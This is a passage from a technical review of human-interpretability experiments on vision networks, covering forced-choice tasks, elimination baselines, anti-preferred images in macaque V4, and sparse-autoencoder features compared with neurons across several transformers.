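Colin and colleagues illustrate the shortcut with a trial in the format of the 2023 experiment. The minimally activating references make it obvious that the unit is not a corn detector, so a participant who sees corn in one of the queries can pick the other. The participant can answer without describing what the maximally activating references have in common, which is hard to put into words.

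To find out how much this matters, they ran a control experiment with two of the nine networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. They replaced the maximally activating references with images ranked 25,000th out of 50,000 by activation, which should reveal little about what activates a unit. They kept the minimally activating references, so participants could still eliminate the wrong query. If the task measured only how well people understand what activates a unit, participants should have scored 50%.

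| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 46 |
| Trials | 2,480 | 1,840 |
| Correct answers | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| 95% confidence interval | 58.1% to 62.0% | 51.3% to 55.9% |

Both results are significantly above 50%, and we can use them to estimate roughly how often elimination works. If participants either eliminate the wrong query or guess, an accuracy of *B* means that they eliminate it in a fraction 2*B* − 1 of trials. That fraction is 20% for ResNet-50 and 7% for ViT-B/32, so most trials are not as easy as the corn example.

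The confidence intervals are probably too narrow because they treat all trials as independent, even though elimination will work better for some units than for others. If the control covered about 80 units per network, and scores varied between units with a standard deviation of 15 points (as in the pilot for the 2023 study), each average would have a standard error of about 1.7 points. ViT-B/32 would then be about two standard errors above chance, and the two networks would differ by a little under three standard errors. Both effects are likely to be real, but the evidence is weaker than the published intervals suggest.

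People could also beat chance in this control without using elimination. Suppose a unit's activation rises steadily with the amount of fine texture in a photograph. A middle-ranked photograph would have more texture than a minimally activating one and look a little more like the correct query, so the replacement images would still contain some information about what activates the unit. The queries alone might also contain clues, although people who saw no references scored close to 50% on GoogLeNet. Showing middle-ranked images in both blocks would reveal how much of the 60% does not depend on the minimally activating references.

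### Does the ranking of the two networks reverse?

Colin and colleagues compare the original scores, 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, with each network's baseline from the control. ResNet-50 scores 23 points above its baseline, and ViT-B/32 about 26 (they give 27). They conclude that the ranking reverses and that raw accuracies cannot be compared between networks.

Subtraction puts a network with a high baseline at a disadvantage, because it has less room to improve. A perfect score would put ResNet-50 only 40 points above its baseline, but ViT-B/32 more than 46. The usual correction for guessing takes this into account. Suppose that people recognize the feature from the maximally activating images in a share *k* of trials and are always right in these, while in all other trials they do as well as people in the control. The score *S* is then

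*S* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*B*

and solving for *k* gives

*k* = (*S* − *B*) / (1 − *B*)

This ratio is 57.5% for ResNet-50 (0.23/0.40) and 56.9% for ViT-B/32 (0.264/0.464), so the two networks are practically level. Colin and colleagues do not make this calculation.

The correction takes its baseline from different people, who had no useful maximally activating images and may have looked harder for other clues. It also assumes that elimination works equally well whether or not the maximally activating images are clear. That may be wrong, because a unit with a clear theme at one end of its ranking may often have one at the other end too. In the extreme case, elimination works only in trials that people would get right without it. The right baseline would then be 50% for both networks, and ResNet-50 would lead by 66% to 60%.

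Signal detection theory suggests another possibility, in which people combine both kinds of evidence in every trial. If the two are independent and people weigh them in the best possible way, the squares of their sensitivities add up:

*d*′²_total = *d*′²_maximal + *d*′²_elimination

Taking the total from the original scores and the second term from the control leaves a sensitivity from the maximally activating images of 1.30 for ResNet-50 and 1.18 for ViT-B/32.

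| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 83% | 80% |
| Score minus baseline | 23 points | 26 points |
| Correction for guessing, baseline from the control | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| Correction for guessing, baseline of 50% | 66% | 60% |
| Sensitivity from maximally activating images | 1.30 | 1.18 |

ViT-B/32 is clearly ahead only when subtraction is used, and even that lead is not statistically convincing. The lead is calculated from four averages, each with its own error, and is little more than one standard error. Neither the reversed ranking nor the original one is therefore well supported.

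The different baselines still complicate comparisons between networks. Nobody has reported baselines for the other seven networks in the 2023 study. Under the same guessing model, elimination added about 4 points to ResNet-50's score and 1.5 points to ViT-B/32's. These amounts are small compared with the 10-point difference the study was designed to detect, but similar to the differences it found. Colin and colleagues respond by replacing the forced choice with tasks that have no second option to eliminate.

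### Is it wrong to use what suppresses a unit?

Colin and colleagues treat elimination as a confound because it relies on knowing what a feature is not about. But a participant who learns from minimally activating images that corn lowers a unit's activation more than almost anything else has learned something specific about that unit. Thousands of units in a network are not corn detectors, but very few of them have corn at the very bottom of their rankings.

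The arithmetic inside a network supports this view. Before any threshold, a typical unit computes a weighted sum

*a* = Σ *w*ᵢ*h*ᵢ + *b*

where the *h*ᵢ are activations in the previous layer, the *w*ᵢ are weights and *b* is a constant. Negative weights are as much a part of the unit as positive ones. In an invented example, feathers add 3 to a unit's activation and corn subtracts 2. A photograph of a hen in a cornfield then produces an activation of 1, while somebody who knows only about the feathers would expect 3.

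But in networks that replace negative activations with zero (a step called ReLU, for rectified linear unit), the next layer receives the same zero whether the activation was slightly or strongly negative. The unit's response to corn therefore affects the rest of the network only where corn cancels out something that would have activated the unit, as in the photograph of the hen. To test whether people understand this, a trial would need to have them compare photographs of feathers with and without corn, rather than use a picture of only corn as the wrong query.

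Elimination is therefore a flaw if the score is supposed to measure whether people can say what a unit detects, because it inflates that score. If the aim is to predict the unit's activation, the minimally activating images are a legitimate part of the explanation.

### Neurons in the monkey brain

Neuroscientists have recently begun to ask the same question about real neurons. In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) recorded V4 neurons in two macaques as they viewed photographs. V4 is an area in the middle of the visual system that responds to shapes, textures and colours. Many of the neurons had a moderate baseline response, which some photographs raised and others lowered. Gondur and colleagues had expected each neuron to respond strongly to a few photographs and hardly at all to the rest. They call the images that produce a neuron's strongest and weakest responses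 preferred and anti-preferred.

They measured this with skewness, a number that is near zero when a distribution has similar tails on both sides and large when it has one long tail of high values:

κ = average of ((*r* − μ)/σ)³

Here *r* is the response to an image, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the responses. The median skewness was 0.87 for 219 V4 neurons and 2.06 for units in a middle layer of ResNet-50. Gondur and colleagues conclude that most real neurons encode anti-preferred images, while units in deep networks often encode only preferred ones.

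Part of this difference arises because they measured the units after negative activations had been set to zero. A normally distributed activation has zero skewness, but setting its negative values to zero raises the skewness to about 1.6. Skewness also varies between networks, even when measured after ReLU. The median skewness was 0.94 for a layer of Xception and 0.44 for a layer of NASNet-Mobile.

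Gondur and colleagues tested whether anti-preferred images suppress a neuron or merely lack features that excite it. They used a small network model of each neuron to search 500,000 photographs for those with the highest and lowest predicted responses, and then showed these to the monkeys. The median response to the predicted anti-preferred photographs was lower than about 94% of responses to random photographs. These photographs also produced lower responses than a blank grey screen, so they must contain something that suppresses the neuron.

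A neuron's anti-preferred images are also hard to guess from its preferred ones, because neurons with similar preferred features usually had different anti-preferred features. A description based on only one of the two therefore leaves out information. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a paper on automatically describing monkey neurons in words, uses both the most and least activating of 1.2 million photographs for the same reason, and calls this essential for neurons that respond to most images to some degree.

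### Can people use anti-preferred images?

Gondur and colleagues then adapted the forced-choice task to test whether such images help people. Responses from real neurons were too noisy, so they used ten of their network models of V4 neurons and ten units from a middle layer of ResNet-50. The participants were unpaid volunteer scientists. In each task, they saw 100 pairs of photographs for one model neuron or unit, chose the photograph they expected to produce the larger response, and learned the correct answer after every pair.

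Before a task, participants saw one of four sets of references:

- 36 preferred images
- 36 anti-preferred images
- 18 of each
- no images

There were 80 tasks, with four sets of references for each of 20 neurons and units. The pairs were much less extreme than in the earlier experiments. The researchers divided the pairs into five groups of 20 by the size of the difference in response, and left out the smallest and largest fifths of all possible differences.

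For the V4 models, participants were right in 80.5% of trials on average. They did best when shown preferred and anti-preferred images together, and did about as well with either kind alone as with no images. For the ResNet-50 units, participants did about equally well with preferred images alone and with both kinds, and worse with only anti-preferred images. Gondur and colleagues conclude that people rely on anti-preferred images to understand V4 neurons but not units in a deep network.

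The comparison is suggestive, but ten neurons and ten units are a small sample, and the paper does not state how many people took part. Anyone who did every task saw each neuron four times, with 100 rounds of feedback each time, and could have remembered some of what they learned. The feedback within a task was also very informative, which may be why preferred images alone were no better than no images for the V4 models. The benefit of combining the two kinds of image is more surprising because the combined set had only half as many of each.

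The anti-preferred images for ResNet-50 units contain useful information, even though people didn't benefit from them. Gondur and colleagues trained small networks on 2,000 example images to predict a unit's activations. Training on preferred images alone worked better than training on random ones, but training on both preferred and anti-preferred images worked much better still. They give the example of a unit that detects dogs. A network trained only on photographs of dogs may concentrate on small differences between breeds, so it also needs to see cats, aeroplanes and fruit to learn what the unit does not respond to. A network can learn this from a thousand varied images, but a person looking at 18 of them may see only a random assortment.

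### Why the results differ for ResNet-50

Minimally activating images helped people with ResNet-50 units in the control experiment, but anti-preferred images did not help them in Gondur and colleagues' task. Colin and colleagues measured how well people do when minimally activating images are almost the only information they have, while Gondur and colleagues also measured how much such images add when people already have preferred ones. If the guessing model is roughly right, the added benefit is about 4 points for ResNet-50, which an experiment with ten units could easily miss.

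That can't explain why anti-preferred images helped so little on their own, but the choice of queries may. In the forced-choice trials of the 2023 study, the wrong query came from the very bottom of the ranking, so it often resembled the minimally activating references. In the newer task, the less activating photograph was usually not extreme, so there was no particular reason for it to resemble the anti-preferred images. Knowing that a unit responds least to corn doesn't help a participant when neither photograph contains any.

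However, the pairs for the V4 models were equally moderate, and there the anti-preferred images did help when people also had preferred ones. A neuron with a baseline response can rise above it or fall below it, so its response to an ordinary photograph can depend on which extreme the photograph looks more like. Eighteen images from each end would show both extremes. A unit that doesn't respond to most images has no second extreme. If Gondur and colleagues took the ResNet-50 activations after ReLU in this task too, many of the anti-preferred images may have failed to activate the unit without having anything in common. The units in the 2023 study included outputs of convolutional and normalization layers, which can be strongly negative, so their minimally activating images were more likely to share a theme.

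Researchers could test this explanation by ranking photographs for the same ResNet-50 units before and after ReLU and running the control experiment with both rankings. If the explanation is right, elimination should work much better with the ranking from before ReLU.

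## Single neurons and learned feature directions

Almost every score so far describes single units. A low score could mean that the network is hard to understand. It could also mean that experimenters are showing people the wrong thing, because the network spreads understandable features over several units and no single unit shows any of them clearly.

### Two features in two neurons

An invented layer with two neurons, A and B, shows the problem. If *f* is the amount of feathers in a photograph and *w* the amount of wheels, the neurons' activations are

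*a*_A = 5*f* + 4*w*

*a*_B = 4*f* + 5*w*

| Photograph | Feathers | Wheels | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot | 4 | 0 | 20 | 16 |
| Bicycle | 0 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Owl | 3 | 0 | 15 | 12 |
| Tractor | 0 | 3 | 12 | 15 |

Neuron A's ranking is parrot, bicycle, owl, tractor, and neuron B's is bicycle, parrot, tractor, owl. Both neurons' top images mix birds and vehicles, although the layer contains everything needed to separate them:

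(5*a*_A − 4*a*_B) / 9 = *f*

(5*a*_B − 4*a*_A) / 9 = *w*

Each of these weighted combinations is a feature direction. Word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, provided an early example. They have different directions for gender and plural, according to an essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for interpretability research.

Responding to a mixture of things doesn't always lower a unit's score. If the references for neuron A show five birds and four vehicles, a participant can still match a bicycle to the vehicles. The task becomes hard when a unit responds to more things than nine references can cover, or to things too subtle for people to sort into groups.

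Separating features is also harder when there are more of them than neurons. Suppose an amount *l* of leaves adds 6*l* to both activations. A photograph with *l* = 3 then gives 18 and 18, but so does one with two units each of feathers and wheels, so the activations alone can't distinguish them. If most photographs contain only a few of the possible features, leaves are the better guess, because that explanation needs only one feature instead of two.

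### How dictionary learning finds directions

Dictionary learning takes a layer's activations for many images, without any labels, and looks for a set of directions (the dictionary) such that a weighted sum of a few of them approximates the activations for each image.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this with a small extra network. If **h** is the list of a layer's activations, the first half of the SAE computes how active each feature is, and the second half rebuilds **h** from the active features:

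**z** = ReLU(W_enc(**h** − **b**) + **c**)

**ĥ** = W_dec **z** + **b**

Each column of W_dec is one feature direction, *z*ₖ is the activation of feature *k*, and **b** and **c** are learned constants. Training adjusts all of these to minimize

‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ Σ|*z*ₖ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, with weight λ. If λ is too small, the SAE can use many features at once, and they may be as mixed as the neurons were. If λ is too large, the reconstruction loses information. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty, keeps the *K* largest features for each input, and sets the rest to zero.

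Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), an older method, stacks the activations for many images into a table **A** and approximates it as **ZD**ᵀ, where **D** contains the directions and **Z** contains the amount of each direction in each image's activations. Neither may contain negative numbers, so directions can't cancel each other out, and in practice many entries are at or near zero.

None of these objectives measures whether people can understand the features. An SAE can have a low reconstruction error and few active features per image, and its features may still make no sense to anybody. An experiment is needed to find out whether people understand SAE features better than neurons.

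### Neurons and directions in the forced-choice task

In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) adapted the forced-choice task to compare single neurons with learned feature directions in ResNet-50. They started with the 80 units, from 43 layers, that Zimmermann and colleagues had tested in 2023. Because NMF requires non-negative activations, they replaced units in convolutional layers with the matching units in the normalization layers that follow. They then paired each neuron with a direction from the same layer.

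1. Find the 300 photographs in ImageNet's validation set that activate the neuron most.
2. Use NMF to split the layer's activations for these photographs into ten directions.
3. Keep the direction that is most often the strongest of the ten.
4. Rank photographs by their activation along this direction instead of by the neuron's activation.

Participants saw nine references from each end of the ranking and picked the matching query, as in the earlier studies. Each person judged either neurons or directions, in 40 trials with a different unit each time. The researchers recruited people through Prolific for three experiments and analysed data from 138, 133 and 122 participants. These 393 people gave 15,720 answers. In the first experiment, each neuron and each direction received about 35 answers. The analysis left out about 30% of the full pool of 560 people. To be included, participants had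 to get at least five of nine practice trials and four of five catch trials right.

In all three experiments, people were significantly more accurate with directions than with neurons. The statistical model accounted for differences in skill between participants and in difficulty between units, so the result doesn't depend on treating every answer as independent. In the first experiment, accuracy with neurons was similar to ResNet-50's 2023 score of about 83%, so directions could improve accuracy by at most about 17 percentage points.

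The third step of the selection gives directions an advantage that neurons lack. If 180 of a neuron's top 300 photographs show birds and 120 show vehicles, the procedure will probably keep a direction for birds and drop the one for vehicles. Participants then compare the neuron's most common component with the whole mixture. Colin and colleagues considered two alternatives. Picking one of the ten directions at random could have selected noise, because a neuron probably mixes fewer than ten patterns. Picking the direction most important to the network's output would have been unfair to the neurons, because nobody had chosen them for their importance. These reasons are good, but the result applies only to the most common component. The rarer ones might be harder to understand, and a full account of what activates the neuron would have to include them.

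Colin and colleagues say the task measures visual coherence, meaning how clearly a set of images shares a pattern. They consider this only a loose proxy for interpretability, because people can group images correctly without knowing why they belong together.

### Controlling for the subject of the photographs

A neuron that responds to fish scales has fish among its maximally activating images and perhaps dogs among its minimally activating ones. Participants can solve a trial for this neuron by choosing the fish over the dog, without noticing the scales. If learned directions match ImageNet's categories more closely than neurons do, this shortcut could explain the directions' whole advantage over neurons.

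In the second experiment, Colin and colleagues tried to limit it by controlling the subjects of the images with WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy from specific to general (terrier, dog, animal). They could not control every trial equally well, so they graded the control on three levels.

People were still more accurate with directions than with neurons. In the last of ResNet-50's four groups of layers, accuracy with neurons dropped sharply compared with the first experiment. This fits the idea that people had been relying on categories there, since late layers respond more to particular classes. But over all layers, the gap between directions and neurons did not differ significantly between the two experiments. A model that let the gap vary with the level of control also had a worse Akaike information criterion, which balances fit against complexity, than one that did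 not (9,120 against 9,116, where lower is better).

The researchers acknowledge that the control was only partly successful. Some trials still had an obvious difference in subject, and matching images at a general level such as "animal" still leaves many clues. The experiment makes it less likely that category matching explains the whole advantage, but it doesn't show how much would remain without such clues.

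### Depth and importance

The advantage of learned directions over single neurons grew with layer depth in all three experiments. Superposition could explain this if neurons in later layers mix more unrelated features, leaving more for the directions to separate. The advantage may also grow because directions in late layers often correspond to whole objects, which people match easily. These explanations are hard to tell apart with a task that people can solve using any visible similarity.

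To measure how important a neuron or direction is to the network, Colin and colleagues set its activation to zero and recorded how far the network's score for the image's class fell:

Δ*y* = *y* − *y*′

Here *y* is the original score and *y*′ is the score after the removal. The drop, averaged over the 300 images that activate each feature most, was significantly larger for directions than for single neurons, with one exception, and the difference was greatest in the deepest layers. Directions were therefore both easier to understand and more important in the same part of the network. This doesn't show that people do better on a direction *because* it is important. Testing that would require comparing important and unimportant directions within a layer.

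The comparison is somewhat uneven because removing a neuron changes one channel, while removing a direction can change hundreds. Some of the larger drop may come from this difference alone. In a revised version, published in 2026 as *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin and colleagues make the safer claim that directions are "at least as decision-relevant" as neurons.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) provides better evidence from three transformers: a ViT trained on labelled images, CLIP, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. For each of 1,500 photographs, the researchers kept only the most important neurons or SAE features in each layer and measured how much of the network's preference for the correct class remained. They repeated this for different numbers of neurons or features and averaged the results.

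| What the researchers kept | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important neurons | 61% | 43% | 32% |
| Most important SAE features | 94% | 85% | 82% |
| Random SAE features | 30% | 28% | 27% |

A small set of features thus explains far more of a decision than an equally small set of neurons. The last row shows that the choice of features matters, but this is a weak test because most features are inactive for any given photograph.

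### Does the basis change the comparison between networks?

In this debate, a basis is the set of directions that researchers treat as the parts of a layer, such as its neurons or a learned dictionary. Networks differ in how much their neurons mix features, so switching from neurons to learned directions could raise some networks' scores more than others and change the ranking.

Suppose people are right 95% of the time about network P's clear features but only 65% of the time about its mixed neurons. If half of its neurons are mixed, its average score is 80%. In network Q, people are right 86% of the time about clear features and 66% of the time about mixed neurons, and 30% of the neurons are mixed, so its average is also 80%. An experiment on neurons would show no difference between P and Q. If a dictionary separated all the mixtures into clear features, P would score 95% and Q would score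 86%.

The revised study by Colin and colleagues covers two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16. In their later study of six transformers, Colin and colleagues describe its result as showing that comparing networks by their neurons can hide differences between them, because superposition affects some networks more than others. This weakens the 2023 finding that nine networks have similar scores. Those nine may still be equally hard to understand neuron by neuron, which matters to anyone who studies neurons, but their learned features could differ more than the scores suggest. The revised study shows that using learned feature directions instead of neurons can change a comparison, but two networks are too few to show how often this happens.

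### Asking people whether a feature makes sense

Colin and colleagues used NMF to extract ten directions from each neuron's set of top images. SAEs usually learn thousands of directions for a whole layer, so they need separate tests.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* compared SAE features with raw neurons in every layer it studied. The researchers rated 640 displays per layer, drawn at random from both kinds, without knowing which kind each one was. Raters scored a display 1 if it made sense, 0.5 for "maybe" and 0 for "no", and also wrote a short explanation. Because the researchers might recognize SAE features on sight, they repeated the test with 16 people who were not experts in the field. Both groups rated SAE features significantly higher than neurons in all layers.

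Features in the early and late layers got higher ratings than those in the middle. Some middle features represented abstract things, like the narrow space between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene, and took a lot of effort to work out. Early features often looked meaningless until the display also marked the patch that activated them most. One early feature responds to L-shaped corners only when they fit inside a single patch, which people couldn't discover from whole photographs. Participants in the forced-choice experiments saw only whole images, which may be why some transformer units scored poorly.

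The ratings have two weaknesses. First, they record only whether people *think* they understand a feature, since raters never had to test their explanations on new images. Second, the neurons were probably a weak baseline. The SAEs describe the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and updates. Layers read weighted sums of these numbers, so no single number has a special role, and there is little reason to expect it to represent one thing. The transformer units in the 2023 study came from feedforward layers, where neurons are more plausibly natural parts of the network. Comparing SAE features with those neurons would be a stricter test.

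### Predicting the activations of two SAE features

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) showed participants images with a feature's activations and asked them to describe what the feature responds to. Participants then predicted, on a scale from 0 to 2, how strongly it would respond in different parts of new images. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This task is more demanding than choosing one of two extreme photographs, because people have to say where the feature responds and how strongly, including in images where it doesn't respond at all.

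The survey covered two SAE features, and the analysis included 16 participants. Most participants correctly described the features as branches and water, but this was not enough for them to predict the activations well. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, and a correlation of 0.51 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in activations.

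The feature was completely inactive in six of the 20 test images. Seven of the 16 participants recognized this for all or nearly all of the six, and these seven had written more detailed descriptions than the others. A vague description such as "trees" would lead a person to expect a response to a leafy crown with no visible branches.

The survey covered only two features, so it is very limited evidence about SAE features in general. Both have everyday names, so they are probably easier than most. The researchers ran the survey mainly to check an automated version of the task, in which a language model takes the participant's place. They did not test neurons, so the survey can't show whether the SAE helped. User studies of vision SAEs are still uncommon. Chiaburu and colleagues point to an exception by Pach and colleagues, who used human judgments to check a score based on how similar a feature's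 top images are.

### How much of the score belongs to the SAE?

A neuron is part of the network, but an SAE feature also depends on choices researchers make after the network is trained. They decide how many features the SAE has, how many can be active at once and how to train it, and its training starts from random weights. Two teams studying the same network could therefore give people different features to judge.

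The size of the dictionary can change what a feature means. A small dictionary may give the best reconstruction by using one direction for feathers. A larger dictionary could have separate directions for parrots, owls and swans, since each photograph would need fewer active features. People would probably find "owls" easier to recognize than "feathers", so the interpretability score could go up even though the network had not changed.

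There is no agreed standard for these settings, so *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* tried a range of values and kept SAEs that left less than 15% of the variation in activations unexplained. Participants never judge the unexplained part, because it belongs to no feature. In their study of six transformers, Colin and colleagues used dictionaries ten times as large as the layer and let 38 features be active per patch, about 0.5% of the 7,680 features in most of their SAEs.

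In a rare comparison of SAE types, Chiaburu and colleagues trained three types on the same networks and scored 200 features from each with their automated task. The table gives the average scores for a set of ImageNet photographs.

| Type of SAE | Share of features active | DINOv2 | ViT | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a sparsity penalty | 50% | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
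| Matching pursuit (picks features one at a time) | 0.8% | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

SigLIP, a network trained on captioned images, ranks first with the standard sparse autoencoder (SAE) and last with the matching pursuit SAE. The same reversal appears in the other two image collections. Training only one type of SAE would therefore have led to a conclusion about the networks that the other type contradicts.

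This is strong evidence for the objection, with two reservations. The scores come from a language model given captions of image patches, and people might have ranked the networks differently. Also, two of the three types of SAE were barely sparse. In the TopK SAE, about 2,460 of 12,288 features were active for each patch, compared with 38 in the study of six transformers. For the standard SAE, Chiaburu and colleagues set λ to 10⁻⁵, although they give 10⁻³ to 10⁻² as the usual range. SAEs with more typical settings might agree more with each other.

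The random starting point of SAE training is harder to deal with, because no starting point is the right one. Chiaburu and colleagues cite several studies that found SAE features to be fragile or unstable. If retraining an SAE changes a network's average score by a standard deviation of 3 points (an invented figure), a comparison of two networks with one SAE each has a standard error of at least 3√2, or about 4.2 points. Showing people more features from the same two SAEs would not bring the error below that. The experimenters would have to train several SAEs for each network and treat them as a sample, as they already do with units and participants.

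Neurons avoid this problem, and they are not an arbitrary basis, since Network Dissection found far fewer recognizable concepts after randomly rotating a layer's units. But the choice of SAE matters less for comparisons within one network. People preferred directions to neurons with both NMF and TopK SAEs, in a convolutional network and in transformers, and in both forced-choice and rating tasks. A peculiarity of one SAE can't explain that pattern, though it could easily explain a gap of a few points between two networks.

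## Asking where a feature responds and what it stands for

Participants in a forced-choice task can answer by elimination whether the task tests neurons or learned features, so Colin and colleagues used two other tasks in their 2026 study of six transformers. In one, participants click where a feature should respond in a new photograph, which measures the feature's localizability. In the other, they describe the feature in words, which measures its semanticity.

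A person may do well on one task and badly on the other. For example, someone who has noticed that a feature responds to a certain kind of curve could point to that curve in a new photograph without having a name for it.

### Features that matter for the same photographs

An SAE finds thousands of features in a network, so a comparison of networks depends on which features people see. Colin and colleagues used the same photographs for every network and chose the features that mattered most for each one. ImageNet's 1,000 categories belong to 559 broader classes, and they picked one random photograph from each class. They trained a simple linear classifier on top of each network and found the three features that contributed most to its decision about each photograph. For a photograph of a parrot, these might be features for beaks, green plumage and branches in one network, and quite different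 features in another.

The researchers left out features that were active on more than 10% of image patches, which removed 7 to 90 candidates per network. Each network had 559 × 3 = 1,677 trials. Some features were important for several photographs, so the number of different features ranged from 545 in CLIP to 1,305 in the larger of two supervised networks (those trained on labelled images).

Each feature therefore received very few answers, compared with 30 per unit in the 2023 study of nine networks. This is a sensible trade if the goal is to score networks. If *n* features receive *m* answers each, the squared standard error of the network's average is

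SE² = σ²_features / *n* + σ²_answers / (*n* · *m*)

where σ_features is the true spread between features and σ_answers is the noise in a single answer. For a fixed budget of *n* · *m* answers, the second term is constant and the first shrinks as *n* grows, so it is best to test as many features as possible. Colin and colleagues also cite a pilot with 80 DINOv2 neurons, but it only compared subsets of those neurons with the average of all 80. Sixty neurons out of 80 will always come close to that average, so the formula is the better argument. The price is that the study can say little about any particular feature.

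### Clicking on a feature

In both tasks, participants see the same explanation of a feature. It consists of a synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs that activate the feature strongly, and, for each photograph, a heatmap of where the feature responds. The heatmaps come from RISE, a method that repeatedly covers random parts of a photograph and records the feature's activation each time. A region is hot on the map if the activation tends to be high when that region is visible.

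In the localizability task, the participant then sees a new photograph without a heatmap and clicks where the feature should be. The computer looks up the clicked pixel in the new photograph's own heatmap, after smoothing it. Let *p* be the share of pixels that are no hotter than the clicked one, and *p*_μ the same share for a pixel with the average heat. The score is

*s* = 0.5 · *p* / *p*_μ, if *p* < *p*_μ

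*s* = 0.5 + 0.5 · (*p* − *p*_μ) / (1 − *p*_μ), otherwise

The coldest pixel scores about 0, a pixel of average heat scores 0.5, and the hottest scores 1. If most of the picture is cool and a small area is very hot, the average heat might be at the 70th percentile. A click at the 91st percentile would then score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21/0.30 = 0.85.

A score above 0.5 ranks the clicked pixel among the pixels with above-average heat. A score of 0.85, for example, means that it is hotter than 70% of them. Someone who knew exactly which area was hotter than average, but clicked at random inside it, would average 0.75 regardless of the area's size.

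### What a random click scores

Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as chance level, but random clicks do not average 0.5 in general. If every pixel is equally likely, *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A share *p*_μ of clicks lands on below-average pixels, where scores run evenly from 0 to 0.5 and average 0.25. The rest land on above-average pixels, where scores average 0.75. The overall average is

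0.25 · *p*_μ + 0.75 · (1 − *p*_μ) = 0.75 − 0.5 · *p*_μ

This equals 0.5 only if *p*_μ is 0.5, meaning half the pixels are hotter than average. Features that respond in a small area have a higher *p*_μ. The study reports medians, so the table also gives the score of the median random click, which is 0.25/*p*_μ when *p*_μ is at least 0.5.

| Percentile of the average heat | Mean score of random clicks | Median score of random clicks | Score of a click at the 91st percentile |
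|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 60th | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| 70th | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| 80th | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| 90th | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.55 |

Neither the paper nor its appendix gives a score for random clicks, so the real baselines of the six networks are unknown. They probably differ, which is the same fault that Colin and colleagues found in the forced-choice task. These differences are unlikely to explain their results, though, because random clicks score lowest for networks with small, concentrated responses, and those networks had the highest scores. Correcting for the baselines would probably widen the gaps between networks.

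A bigger worry is that people don't click at random. Each new photograph seems to be one of the 559 shared ones, and the features were chosen because they helped to classify it, so many of them probably respond somewhere on the main object. A participant who ignored the explanation and clicked on that object could do quite well. In the earlier occlusion experiments, people beat chance without any references. The localizability study had no group without an explanation, so we can't tell how much of the score comes from the explanation. The score people would get without one might also differ between networks, if some rely on the object and others more on its surroundings.

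### Describing a feature

In the semanticity task, participants write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues score the descriptions in two ways.

*Plausibility* measures whether a description fits the feature's photographs. The researchers cut a 96 × 96 pixel square from each of the nine photographs, around the point where the feature responds most strongly. The score is the average CLIP similarity between the description and the nine squares. Actual scores range from 0.13 to 0.35, compared with an average of 0.19 for descriptions paired with photographs from a different feature.

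The small squares are meant to make precise descriptions score higher. In one example, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both score 0.312 when CLIP is given whole photographs. When it is given only the squares, "stingray's bulging eyes" scores 0.29 and "stingray" scores 0.261.

*Agreement* measures whether different people describe a feature in the same way. A language model turns each description into a list of numbers, and a feature's score is the average similarity between all pairs of its descriptions. This requires several descriptions per feature, so the researchers used a subset of about 300 features per network, spread evenly from the least to the most localizable.

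Neither score measures whether a description holds for photographs the participant has not seen. Ten people who mistake a feather detector for a bird detector could score well on both. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that plausibility is only a proxy, since most of the networks they studied cannot be used to check whether a sentence matches one of their features.

### Results for six transformers

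The two supervised networks, ViT-S and ViT-B, have the same design, but ViT-S is smaller. The other four networks are the same size as ViT-B. They are foundation models, which developers train on very large image collections and then adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions.

The researchers recruited about 440 people through Prolific. They analysed roughly 13,400 answers from the 377 who passed at least four of six practice trials and all four catch trials, and took a normal amount of time. Of these, 4,470 were descriptions and the rest were clicks. The table gives the median scores, with localizability multiplied by 100.

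| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localizability | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Localizability, other heatmaps | 69.2 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 72.4 | 72.2 | 57.8 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

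Colin and colleagues report that ViT-B scored significantly higher than every foundation model on localizability, plausibility and agreement. For ViT-B, the typical click landed on a pixel hotter than 72% of the above-average pixels. For DINOv2 the figure was only 42%, so people usually found the right area but not its centre.

A heatmap only estimates where a feature responds, so the researchers checked RISE by rescoring the same clicks with heatmaps from another method, HSIC (second row). ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 fell from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S dropped below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The rank correlation between the two orderings is 0.71, which is not significant with six networks (*p* = 0.11). The low localizability of DINOv2 and SigLIP is therefore robust, but the gap between ViT-B and the better foundation models may be very small.

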